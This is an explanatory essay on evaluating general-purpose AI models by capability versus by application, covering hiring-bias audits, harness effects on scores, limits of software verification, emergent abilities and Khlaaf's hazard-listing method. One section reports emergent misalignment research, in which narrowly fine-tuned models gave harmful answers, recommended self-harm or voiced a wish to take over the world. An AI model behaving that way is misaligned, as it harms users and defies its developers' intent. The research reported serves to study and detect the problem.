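# Evaluating general-purpose AI models by capability rather than by application

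## What is a general-purpose model, and in what two ways can it be evaluated?

A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that can do many distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. The best-known kind is the large language model, which produces text and powers chatbots and coding assistants. Others generate images or predict the structure of molecules. A task-specific system does one defined job, such as scoring loan applications or ranking job applicants. Evaluating an AI system means testing it to find out how well it works, what it can do or what harm it could cause. Auditors and regulators developed many of their methods on task-specific systems, where an evaluator can test how well the system does its job. A general-purpose model has no single defined job, and people disagree about what an evaluator should examine instead.

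### How developers make a language model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes building a model as a series of stages. Developers collect an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet, filter out duplicates and harmful material, and then pretrain the model. A training program gives the model a passage with a word missing, usually the next one, and the model returns a probability for each candidate word. The program compares these probabilities with the actual word and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next, to make the correct word slightly more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This is called self-supervised learning because the text already contains the answers,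 so nobody has to label them.

The result, a base model, is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. So developers fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of data, such as examples of good answers to users' questions. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the training program rewards the desirable ones and penalises the rest. The reward can come from people's ratings or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

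Pretraining teaches a model to predict missing words, a task few people need a model for. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain that a model trained to fill gaps in arbitrary text forms an internal representation of words and how they relate. The same representation can then be used for translating, summarising, programming and other tasks that nobody trained the model for, though they leave open whether it amounts to meaning. Fine-tuning adjusts the model without removing this representation. Someone can fine-tune a model without knowing how its makers built it, and the makers need not know what the fine-tuning is for. By contrast, the developer of a task-specific system will usually build another one from scratch for a new task.

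### Model, system and application

A model on its own takes an input and returns an output. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having no memory between calls and no ability to act. A system is one or more models together with other components, such as a chat window, a filter for harmful content or access to the web. An application is a model put to a particular use, with its interface, tools, users and setting. In Bengio and colleagues' example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system; a customer service chatbot that another company builds on a general-purpose model is an application.

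An agent is a system too. Its software, which engineers call the harness, runs the model in a loop of reading the current state, choosing an action, carrying it out, and looking at the result. Even the simplest test of a model needs some software like this to supply the questions and collect the answers, so a test score always reflects both the model and the software around it.

### Harm, risk and ability

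A system that screens CVs can illustrate the terms that evaluators use.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or loss to people, property or the environment | A qualified applicant loses the chance of a job |
| Hazard | A condition that can lead to harm | The system scores CVs lower when they carry certain names |
| Risk | How likely a hazard is to lead to harm, taken together with how severe the harm would be | The chance that those lower scores cost people interviews, and how much those people lose |
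| Benchmark | A fixed set of test items with a scoring rule | 10,000 past applications, with credit for ranking the successful ones higher |
| Performance | The score a system gets on a particular test | The system's result on those 10,000 applications |
| Capability | What a system is able to do, whichever test items an evaluator happens to choose | Picking out relevant experience from a CV in any layout |
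| Propensity | What a system tends to do when it could act in several ways | Preferring the younger of two equally qualified applicants |

The definitions of hazard and risk come from safety engineering. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) complains that writers on AI use the two words interchangeably, and uses an example to distinguish them. The hazard is that a language model completes text in a biased way that harms some groups or benefits others disproportionately. To determine the risk, an assessor must assign this hazard a severity and a likelihood. In Khlaaf's example, the severity is "critical", which means injuries to several people or serious errors affecting many, and the likelihood is "occasional", which means between one in a thousand and one in ten.

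*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's capability from its propensity. In one example, a system may be able to assign staff to tasks for the greatest productivity but still give out responsibilities unfairly because it tends to favour one gender or age group. In the paper's account, more capability never makes success on a task less likely, but a propensity can do so by being either too strong or too weak. For example, a system might be offered a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A system that is too cautious takes the $10, and one that is too reckless takes the 1% chance of $500, which is worth $5 on average.

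### Testing a system that has one task

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) notes that researchers typically represent a task as a mapping from a space of inputs to a space of outputs. For a task-specific system, both spaces are known, so the developer can use the standard test. The developer keeps some data with known outcomes out of training, runs the system on it and counts how often the predictions match the outcomes.

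Eightfold.ai, which sells hiring software, ran such a test on its own product. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used about 10,000 candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024, each labelled by whether the candidate had progressed, for instance to an on-site interview or an offer. A parser removed names and other personal details from every CV and put the rest into a standard form. The company had trained its model, Match Score, only on earlier data. The model achieved a ROC AUC of 0.85, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

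The test for bias took the share of each group that scored at or above the median and divided the lowest share by the highest. Under the "four-fifths rule" used by US employment regulators, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Match Score's ratio across racial groups was 0.957.

The same paper ran nine general-purpose models through the test with only a prompt. The best scored 0.77 on accuracy, and their ratios across racial groups ranged from 0.640 to 0.809, though on gender GPT-4o beat the company's product, 0.997 to 0.933. The study is a useful example of the method, but its ranking deserves some suspicion, because a vendor that compares its trained product with rivals not trained for the task is likely to win. The label also records only what recruiters decided, and they may not have picked the people who would have done the job well.

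Wang and colleagues identify three properties that a task-specific evaluation like this can have. It has a clear target, because the evaluator can measure the same objective that the developer trained the system towards. It has a bounded scope, because the system takes in CVs and job descriptions and produces a score, and the evaluator can assume that it will do nothing else. Its results are also reproducible, so another evaluator with the same inputs, outputs and metrics should get the same numbers. Wang and colleagues present these properties as reasonable expectations, not guarantees. Match Score is proprietary, for example, so an outsider would need the company's cooperation to repeat the test.

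### The same questions put to a general-purpose model

An employer planning to use a model on job applicants wants to know something other than how well it predicts missing words. Evaluators therefore choose a target, such as reasoning or bias, write or collect questions meant to test it, and report a score. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) objects that evaluators treat these scores as measurements of capability without defining "capability" for the benchmark, so it is unclear what a higher score shows. Wang and colleagues also object that benchmark questions often bear little resemblance to the work people give these models, and that the link from capabilities to performance on real tasks is "often quite tenuous".

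Naming a task, such as CV screening, leaves details open. In their published CV-screening prompt, Anzenberg and colleagues set out six criteria, asked for step-by-step reasoning and forbade judging by race, gender or other protected attributes. For the same task, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told their models to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no". Whoever writes the prompt decides these details for a general-purpose model, whereas the developer of Match Score decided them in training.

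Eightfold's parser gives every CV the same form, but a general-purpose language model accepts any text, and small additions to that text can make a large difference. Earlier studies had suggested that a simple instruction in the prompt not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that racial and gender gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared when researchers added details a real employer would include, such as a company name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps appeared in leading commercial models of the time as well as open ones. An evaluator who tested only the prompt without these details would have passed those models.

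A hiring test does not cover the risks in a model's other uses. Wang and colleagues point out that people use the same models to write children's stories, which might contain unsuitable material; to draft legal documents, which might contain fabrications or leak client information; and to write code, which might have security holes.

Reproducing a model's score can require using the same harness, the software that runs the model during the test. The clearest example is from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that a player has to work out without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness let the model carry forward notes that it chose to keep. The other, adapted to OpenAI's models, preserved the model's reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. At the same "max" reasoning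 setting, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapted one. Both measurements are sound, and neither is obviously the score of the model itself.

Scores still vary when the harness is held fixed. Wiedmann and colleagues had agents carry out four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, while varying the instructions, the time allowed, the size of the model and other settings. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. The information agents were given about the task also affected scores more than model size did. A single run of an agent is therefore weak evidence, although the exact figure may not hold elsewhere because all the models came from one open family, Qwen3.5.

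Layout also affects results. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote CVs for 102 invented candidates in different styles while keeping the qualifications the same. Depending on the model, the outcome changed in 29% to 46% of comparisons between two candidates. The models were small and old, and stronger ones may well do better. Still, two evaluators who formatted the same candidates' CVs differently could have reached different verdicts on these models.

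An evaluator can suppress some of this. Gao and colleagues set their models to pick the most probable answer every time, which should make repeat runs give the same answers. They showed 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in having a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. The later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. One model from 2023 is weak evidence for a claim about generations of models, but the result shows that a bias audit no longer applies once a company switches to a new model, even if the prompt and the job stay the same.

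### Two ways to evaluate

Specifying a use removes much of this difficulty. Anzenberg and colleagues could test nine general-purpose models on hiring because their prompt supplied a task and their parser supplied the inputs. One approach is therefore to **assess each application**. The evaluator considers the model together with its prompt, tools, users and setting, identifies the hazards that arise there, and tests for them. Khlaaf would have developers start by writing an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The findings apply only to that application. Wang and colleagues, whose three properties frame the comparison above, favour this approach for regulation and would tie rules to a model's technical properties only as a last resort.

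The alternative is to **assess what the underlying model can do**, regardless of how it will be used. An evaluator might test general abilities such as reasoning, or look for particular ones that would enable severe harm, such as helping someone build a weapon. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause or materially enable "critical harm" before releasing it. The European Union's AI Act already puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. A finding about the model applies to every application built on it, including those nobody has thought of yet, provided that what the model does in tests is a fair guide to what it will do in use. Assessing applications doesn't need that assumption, but it requires knowing what the applications are.

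## How do trained models differ from programmed software?

Most methods for checking ordinary software depend on a written description of what the software should do. Nobody writes a complete description for a trained model, so these methods can't be applied directly to general-purpose models.

### One tax bill, calculated twice

Suppose a country charges no tax on the first 12,000 of a person's income, 20% on the part between 12,000 and 50,000, and 40% on anything above that. In Python, a common programming language, the whole calculation takes seven lines:

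```
def tax(income):
    if income <= 12000:
        return 0
    elif income <= 50000:
        return 0.20 * (income - 12000)
    else:
        return 7600 + 0.40 * (income - 50000)
```

For an income of 60,000, the computer goes to the last line, where 7,600 is the tax on the whole 20% band. It adds 40% of the remaining 10,000 and returns 11,600.

Someone could instead describe the same bands to a language model and ask for the tax on 60,000. The computer splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives probabilities for the next token, as it did in pretraining. The computer picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A current model will almost certainly reach 11,600 too, but the grounds for expecting a right answer next time are different.

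A programmed tax calculator has a specification, the tax law, and a reader can match each line of its code to a rule. It accepts only a number. A general-purpose model's developers never specified a tax calculator, but the model will answer tax questions, even from someone who freelanced for three months, took some pay in shares and moved abroad in June. No document lists which of these questions the model should handle or what the correct answers are.

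A programmer typed the 20% rate into the program, whereas a model's skill with tax bands comes from training. Willison (2022) quotes a comparison by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which the training data and the outline of the network are the source code, and training compiles them into the finished product, much as a compiler translates human-readable code into machine instructions. The comparison is right about effort, since developers spend much of theirs collecting and cleaning data. But a compiler preserves the meaning of the code, so a rate of 20% is still 20% afterwards. Nobody can work out what rate a model will apply by reading its training data.

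Six well-chosen tests are enough to check the program for every income, because reading the code shows that each of its three branches is a straight line, and two correct points fix a line. With the model, a right answer for 60,000 doesn't guarantee a right answer for 60,001, or for the same question in different words, so an evaluator has to sample. If the model correctly answers 1,000 random tax questions, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%, but only for questions drawn in the same way.

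If the programmer had typed `0.40 * income` in the last line, charging the top rate on everything, the program would return 24,000 for an income of 60,000. Anyone stepping through it would quickly find the faulty line. Fixing that line can't affect people earning less than 50,000, because the program never runs it for them. If the model returns 24,000, an engineer can record every multiplication that led to the answer and will find that the computer did each one correctly. The engineer can then reword the prompt, have the model write and run a program like the one above, or fine-tune the model on more tax questions. The program's arithmetic can be checked, but the figures that go into it still come from the model. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks.

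### Is a model software at all?

David Manheim once argued that AI is not software, because people develop it differently and it behaves and fails differently. Readers objected that a model runs as code, since its matrix multiplications are instructions like any others, and the same input gives the same output when the random choices are fixed. One reader suggested that AI is software in roughly the way that a person is chemistry. In a follow-up written with help from Abram Demski, Manheim accepted this and restated his claim, saying that the human body is chemistry but that chemistry is seldom a useful level for thinking about a person. Demski made a similar comparison with hardware. Software never does anything that hardware doesn't do, but someone who insisted on this would have failed to predict that programming would become a profession.

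A better objection is that people don't understand large programs either. Commenters brought up monstrous spreadsheets, and software so tangled that a fault might lie in the application, a driver, the firmware or the chip. Manheim replies that every large software project has people who understand at least large sections of it, because nobody could develop it otherwise, whereas developers can build a deep learning model without anyone understanding its parts. This is right about how people build software, but it is less help to an auditor facing a thirty-year-old banking system whose programmers have retired. Even there, though, the rules are in the code and a patient reader can recover them. The commenter who described the tangled software added that engineers eventually learned to separate their systems into layers and may yet do the same with models, though Manheim is sceptical.

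Developers give up specifications when they can't write down the rules. Tax bands fit into seven lines of code, but nobody has managed to write down the rules of English. One participant in the same discussion had expected computers to understand English through increasingly sophisticated formal grammars. Computational linguists largely abandoned that idea because training a system on many sentences that people had parsed by hand worked better.

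### What happens to the usual safety checks

Manufacturers of aircraft, cars and industrial control systems have to give evidence that their software is safe, and the standard techniques assume that engineers can tell what a system does from how they designed and built it. Khlaaf points out that this assumption fails for a trained model, because its design determines how it learns and not what it learns. An inspector could verify the whole design, including the layout of the network and the procedure for adjusting the weights, and conclude only that the model will get better at predicting text. Khlaaf names static analysis, formal verification and comprehensive testing as techniques that don't carry over to trained models.

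Static analysis means examining code without running it. A tool could find an unreachable branch in the tax program, or a variable that was never given a value. It can find the same errors in the code that runs a model, but the model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, and an unsafe set of weights looks much like a safe one.

Coverage testing measures how much of the code the tests have run. Three tests are enough to run every branch of the tax program. A language model runs essentially the same lines of code for every question, so a single question about the weather would cover nearly all of the code without showing how well the model answers tax questions.

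Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property for every possible input. For the tax program, one could prove that earning one more unit of income never adds more than 0.40 to the tax owed. Researchers can also prove properties of neural networks. The classic example is a proof that, for a given picture, no change to the pixels smaller than a set amount will alter an image classifier's label. Such a proof covers only that picture and slight variations of it. Proofs are harder for larger networks, but general-purpose models present an earlier obstacle that faster tools would not remove. Somebody has to state the property formally, and a requirement such as "never gives harmful financial advice" is not a formula.

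Khlaaf wrote in 2023 that equivalents of these techniques for models were missing or still under development. Finding the mechanism inside a network that produces a given ability is a weaker aim than proof, but progress on it is also slow. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey since updated with work from 2026, reports that researchers are beginning to find such mechanisms for a handful of abilities. Most of the 137 abilities on the best-known list have not been tested in this way.

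Safety integrity levels are also hard to apply to trained models. Each level sets a target for how rarely a safety function may fail when needed. Engineers can estimate this for a valve by counting failures, because valves wear out at random. Software fails systematically, with the same bug producing the same failure whenever the conditions recur. Software standards such as IEC 61508 therefore assign each level a set of development techniques, which become more rigorous as the level rises. Following all of these techniques when building a model would improve the code but would not constrain what the model learns.

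Khlaaf still wants engineers to apply formal methods to the software around a model, and mentions a case in which an invalid number in such code led to uncontrolled acceleration. The paper also proposes extending these methods to the history of the training data, since much of a model's behaviour comes from that data.

### Fifty classifiers with the same score

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) used task-specific systems to examine whether a good test score is enough when an engineer can't inspect the rules inside a model. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data.

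The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising objects in photographs. The copies had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. They then tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, on the most heavily distorted versions of those photographs in the ImageNet-C benchmark, and on ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in varied settings.

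| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

Accuracy fell on distorted pictures, as expected. The last column shows that the 50 models are practically interchangeable on ordinary photographs, but on pixelated ones, two models one standard deviation either side of the mean are almost five points apart. A model's score on the ordinary test gave little indication of its rank on the distorted ones. The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger, more accurate network and found the same problem, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 on the benchmark's altered-contrast ones.

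The medical part of the study matters more in practice, because nobody would rely on a classifier that is right 20% of the time. The team fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from retinal images, again varying only the seed. The copies' accuracy varied significantly more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The accuracy of ten models for diagnosing skin conditions also varied more within some skin types than overall. That evidence is weaker, because chance could explain the spread for one of the two skin types that stood out, and D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

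Tests can underspecify a program too. Two programmers could write tax calculators that agree on every test but disagree on negative incomes. A reviewer can compare the code and find the line where they differ. With two sets of weights, the practical method is to guess which conditions might make the models behave differently and test those. A company that trains a large model only once also never sees the other models the same process could have produced.

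### A narrow change with wide effects

When a programmer edits one branch of the tax program, the other branches stay as they were, but fine-tuning a model on one task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to behave safely, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to prompts unrelated to code, including a remark about being bored. This is called emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. In such experiments, models have produced answers that recommend self-harm or express a wish to take over the world.

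Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also produce the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reproduced it with wrong advice in eight subject areas. It also found the effect in models that had never had safety training, which counts against the view that fine-tuning merely wears safety training away.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) later measured how often misalignment appeared in three models narrowly fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports respectively. Each model answered each of 168 questions from outside its fine-tuning subject eight times, for a total of 1,344 answers. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

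Rates like these depend heavily on how the model is fine-tuned. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two open models separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports, but filled half of each training set with ordinary conversations. Only one of the six resulting models became noticeably misaligned, with a rate of 18%, give or take 8 points. Six small models are not many, but the result suggests that mixing in ordinary conversations is an easy precaution for companies that fine-tune on narrow data.

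Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied what makes emergent misalignment stronger or weaker. In most of their runs, the better a model fitted the narrow training data, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. An automated judge scored answers for harmlessness, with higher scores for safer answers. Average scores ranged from 73 to 99 depending on the question, so an evaluator who asked only the high-scoring questions could have missed the problem.

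Some of this unevenness is predictable. Zhang and colleagues used the network's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning to account for 20% to 50% of the variation in the later scores.

They also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site, using the lowest-rated answers in one run and the highest-rated in another. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some. The paper mentions this result only in passing, and it needs replication. If it replicates, even a company with good data and good intentions would have to retest a model after fine-tuning, with questions on subjects far from the training data.

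This work also suggests that some faults in a model can be traced. The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many "features", each of which tends to correspond to a recognisable theme. Strengthening one feature, which they labelled a "toxic persona", made a model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. In some cases they could use the feature to detect misalignment before it appeared in a sample of the model's answers. Further fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data also reversed the misalignment.

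Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did similar work on four open models. By adjusting single features, they raised the share of misaligned answers in well-behaved models to as much as 62% and reversed most of the misalignment in misaligned models. They then searched a million web documents from a training collection for text that activates these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This is progress in debugging, but it is still far from finding a faulty line of code. A feature is a statistical summary of activity across the network, and the researchers already knew what sort of misbehaviour they were trying to explain.

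### Abilities that nobody specified

Much of what people value in general-purpose models is also absent from any specification. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) noted that models can do many tasks that developers did not explicitly include in pretraining, and that probably nobody knows the full range of these tasks. Their paper is best known for the stronger claim that some abilities are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. When plotted against model size, performance stays close to random guessing and then rises steeply.

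Arithmetic was the standard example of an ability that improves sharply as models grow. Berti and colleagues describe results in which a model with 6 billion parameters (mostly weights) got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Experts could also misread a model's failure. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network's design or the way they had trained it might be the cause, and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without that change.

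If this is how abilities arrive, then a hazardous one could arrive the same way, and tests on a small model would give no warning about a larger one. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the reported jumps came from the method of scoring. Their reasoning starts from the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token and which falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration they assume that a model with $N$ parameters has a loss of $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, where $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then

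$$p = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

which also rises smoothly. But if a test gives credit only when all $k$ tokens of an answer are right, and errors are independent, the model scores about $p^k$. The same arithmetic applies to any task that consists of several steps. With ten steps:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
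| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

If a model's accuracy on each step improves from 0.80 to 0.95, the last column shows steady progress, but its score on a test that requires all ten steps would jump from 11% to 60%. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions and appear to lack the ability altogether.

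Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on real models. When they scored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved gradually instead of jumping, and when they used more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. Many of the reported jumps came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified there appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Wei and colleagues had already raised the possibility that scoring produced the jumps, and had found that loss improved in small models whose scores stayed flat, but they considered this an incomplete explanation.

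Partial credit can hide large errors. In an example from Berti and colleagues, the correct sum is 9,724 and a model answers 2,724. The answer earns most of the marks because only one digit is wrong, but it is off by 7,000 and would be useless to someone paying a tax bill. The smooth curve and the steep one can both describe the same models accurately, but the smooth one helps in forecasting, while the steep one is closer to what a user would notice.

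### What later work found about the jumps

Some jumps remain under gentler scoring. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Du and others (2024) that scored models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters by the probability they gave to the right answer. The scores still jumped when a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain value, largely regardless of the model's size.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that partly supports both sides. Most graphs of ability against size use one training run for each size, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the runs with different random seeds. They trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At the smallest sizes, every network failed. Above a certain size, the networks split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that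 mostly failed, with few in between, and the share that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains one network of each size may therefore see a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues scored the networks by loss, so all-or-nothing marking could not have created it.

The same thing happened with a real language model, though less impressively. Researchers reset part of a 0.5-billion-parameter model 80 times with different seeds and continued its training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. With 5% exam questions, nearly every copy scored close to zero. With 10%, some copies stayed near zero while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored roughly 25% or more. The two groups differed mostly in whether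 the copies had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a modest ability.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network for the cause of emergent capabilities in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, using ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeating sequence of numbers. The ability appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run, and never appeared in some of the small models. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes acquired it, and larger models acquired it sooner on average.

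The change coincided with new attention patterns, which determine how much the network draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. When the researchers copied these patterns into the version saved just before the change, most of the ability appeared in that version too. This is good evidence that the network itself changes abruptly, regardless of the scoring rule. However, all of these models are tiny by current standards, and nobody will train a leading model two hundred times to see how its abilities vary.

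Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This is compatible with abrupt changes in individual runs, because averaging over many models with different histories smooths out such changes.

For predicting what the next model will be able to do, it matters less whether performance changes sharply than whether it changes predictably, and often it has not. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others it jumped, fluctuated, got worse as models improved, or followed no visible trend. Details of the set-up could also change the result. On one test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one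 research group's results and improved steadily in another's, even though both groups used some of the same training data.

Forecasts are more accurate when based on pretraining loss instead of model size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and others in which models with the same training data and the same loss had similar abilities, even when their size and design differed. However, developers change their data from one model to the next, and Berti and colleagues cite a case in which two models with equal loss had dramatically different abilities. A developer can therefore forecast a new model's general level fairly well, but has to test the model once it exists to find out whether it has a particular ability, such as finding security holes.

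## Can a general-purpose model's hazards be listed application by application?

A company that deploys a new model can decide what to use it for, even though nobody can fully predict what the model will be able to do. Khlaaf bases her method of risk assessment on that decision. She argues that evaluating a general-purpose model as a whole is intractable, because it has too many applications and each brings its own risks. Instead, she says, whoever deploys the model should describe each intended use and assess it separately.

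### The case for starting from the use

The term "operational design domain" comes from self-driving cars, where it refers to the roads, weather and other conditions that a car can handle. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm, so a claim that a car is safe means little unless it specifies the conditions.

Khlaaf also compares AI with aviation. Regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements. They have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle for every purpose, and they certify airliners without one. She thinks it would be unproductive to insist that evaluators first work out how to test a model on every conceivable task.

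She also argues that AI developers often treat a system as safe if it does what they intended, whereas safety engineers ask whom it could hurt even when it works as intended. In her example, an ordinary requirement for a self-driving car is that it must get into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. An engineer can write that rule only after learning that the car will share the road with other people. Similarly, a model that sometimes gets dates wrong is dangerous if it is used to write prescriptions, but only a nuisance if it is used for a pub quiz.

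### How the assessment works

Khlaaf's operational design domain for AI has five categories, which she offers as a baseline for others to extend.

| Category | What the assessor records | Entries in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field in which people will use the system, such as law or human health | 17 |
| Users and agents | The roles people play, such as end user, data labeller or human overseer | 8 |
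| Vector | The part of the system through which a hazard arises, such as the training data or the interface | Several groups, with subdivisions |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability and race | 19 |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose, such as data, money or computing power | 7 |

The assessors should come from several professions, including engineering, security and law. They begin by choosing one application and one level of detail, such as the product's specification, design or maintenance. They then go through every entry in every category, even those that look harmless, and ask what hazards could arise when the entries combine. For each hazard, they record its source, its trigger and its possible effects.

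Next, the assessors rate each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The two ratings show which hazards to deal with first. They then propose measures to reduce each risk, rate the hazards again and repeat until no unacceptable risk remains. These measures become the system's safety requirements.

One of Khlaaf's entries concerns a classifier that detects skin cancer. The source of the hazard is training data that does not properly represent some groups of patients. The trigger is use on darker skin, and the effect is a higher chance that the classifier misses a cancer. She rates this hazard 2B (critical and probable). A team might respond by collecting more images or by limiting the product to the skin types it has tested well on.

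The likelihood rating is the weakest part of the method. Khlaaf says that working out how often a model will fail is an open problem, and leaves it outside the scope of her paper. Without good numbers, the ranking depends on the assessors' judgement. A company can count the failures of an application it is running, but a model has no failure rate independent of its use, because the rate depends on what people ask it to do.

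### How quickly the list grows

For a single application, there are 8 × 19 × 7 = 1,064 combinations of users, protected characteristics and assets. With one application in each of the 17 domains, there are 18,088. But the domains are very broad, since "human health" would cover both the skin cancer classifier and an app that suggests stretches. If each domain contained only ten distinct applications, there would be 170 assessments and 180,880 combinations, without counting the vector. When the developer replaces the model, all 170 assessments need at least a review.

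These figures exaggerate the work, because most combinations contain no hazard. Khlaaf's entry on a calculation error that makes a self-driving car accelerate involves no protected characteristic, and an experienced team could quickly dismiss thousands of such combinations. The work also depends on who does the listing. A hospital with one AI product needs one assessment, while the developer of the underlying model would need one for every product built on it.

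### What people use chatbots for

A list would be more manageable if most people used these models for the same few things. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's own study, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and mid-2025. A language model sorted one message from each conversation into one of 24 categories, so no researcher had to read users' messages. The researchers grouped the categories into seven topics, three of which (practical guidance, writing and seeking information) accounted for about 77% of conversations.

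The list has only seven topics, but each is much broader than an application. Even the 24 categories are broad. "Health, Fitness, Beauty, or Self-Care", for example, would include both a question about pimples and a question about stopping a medicine.

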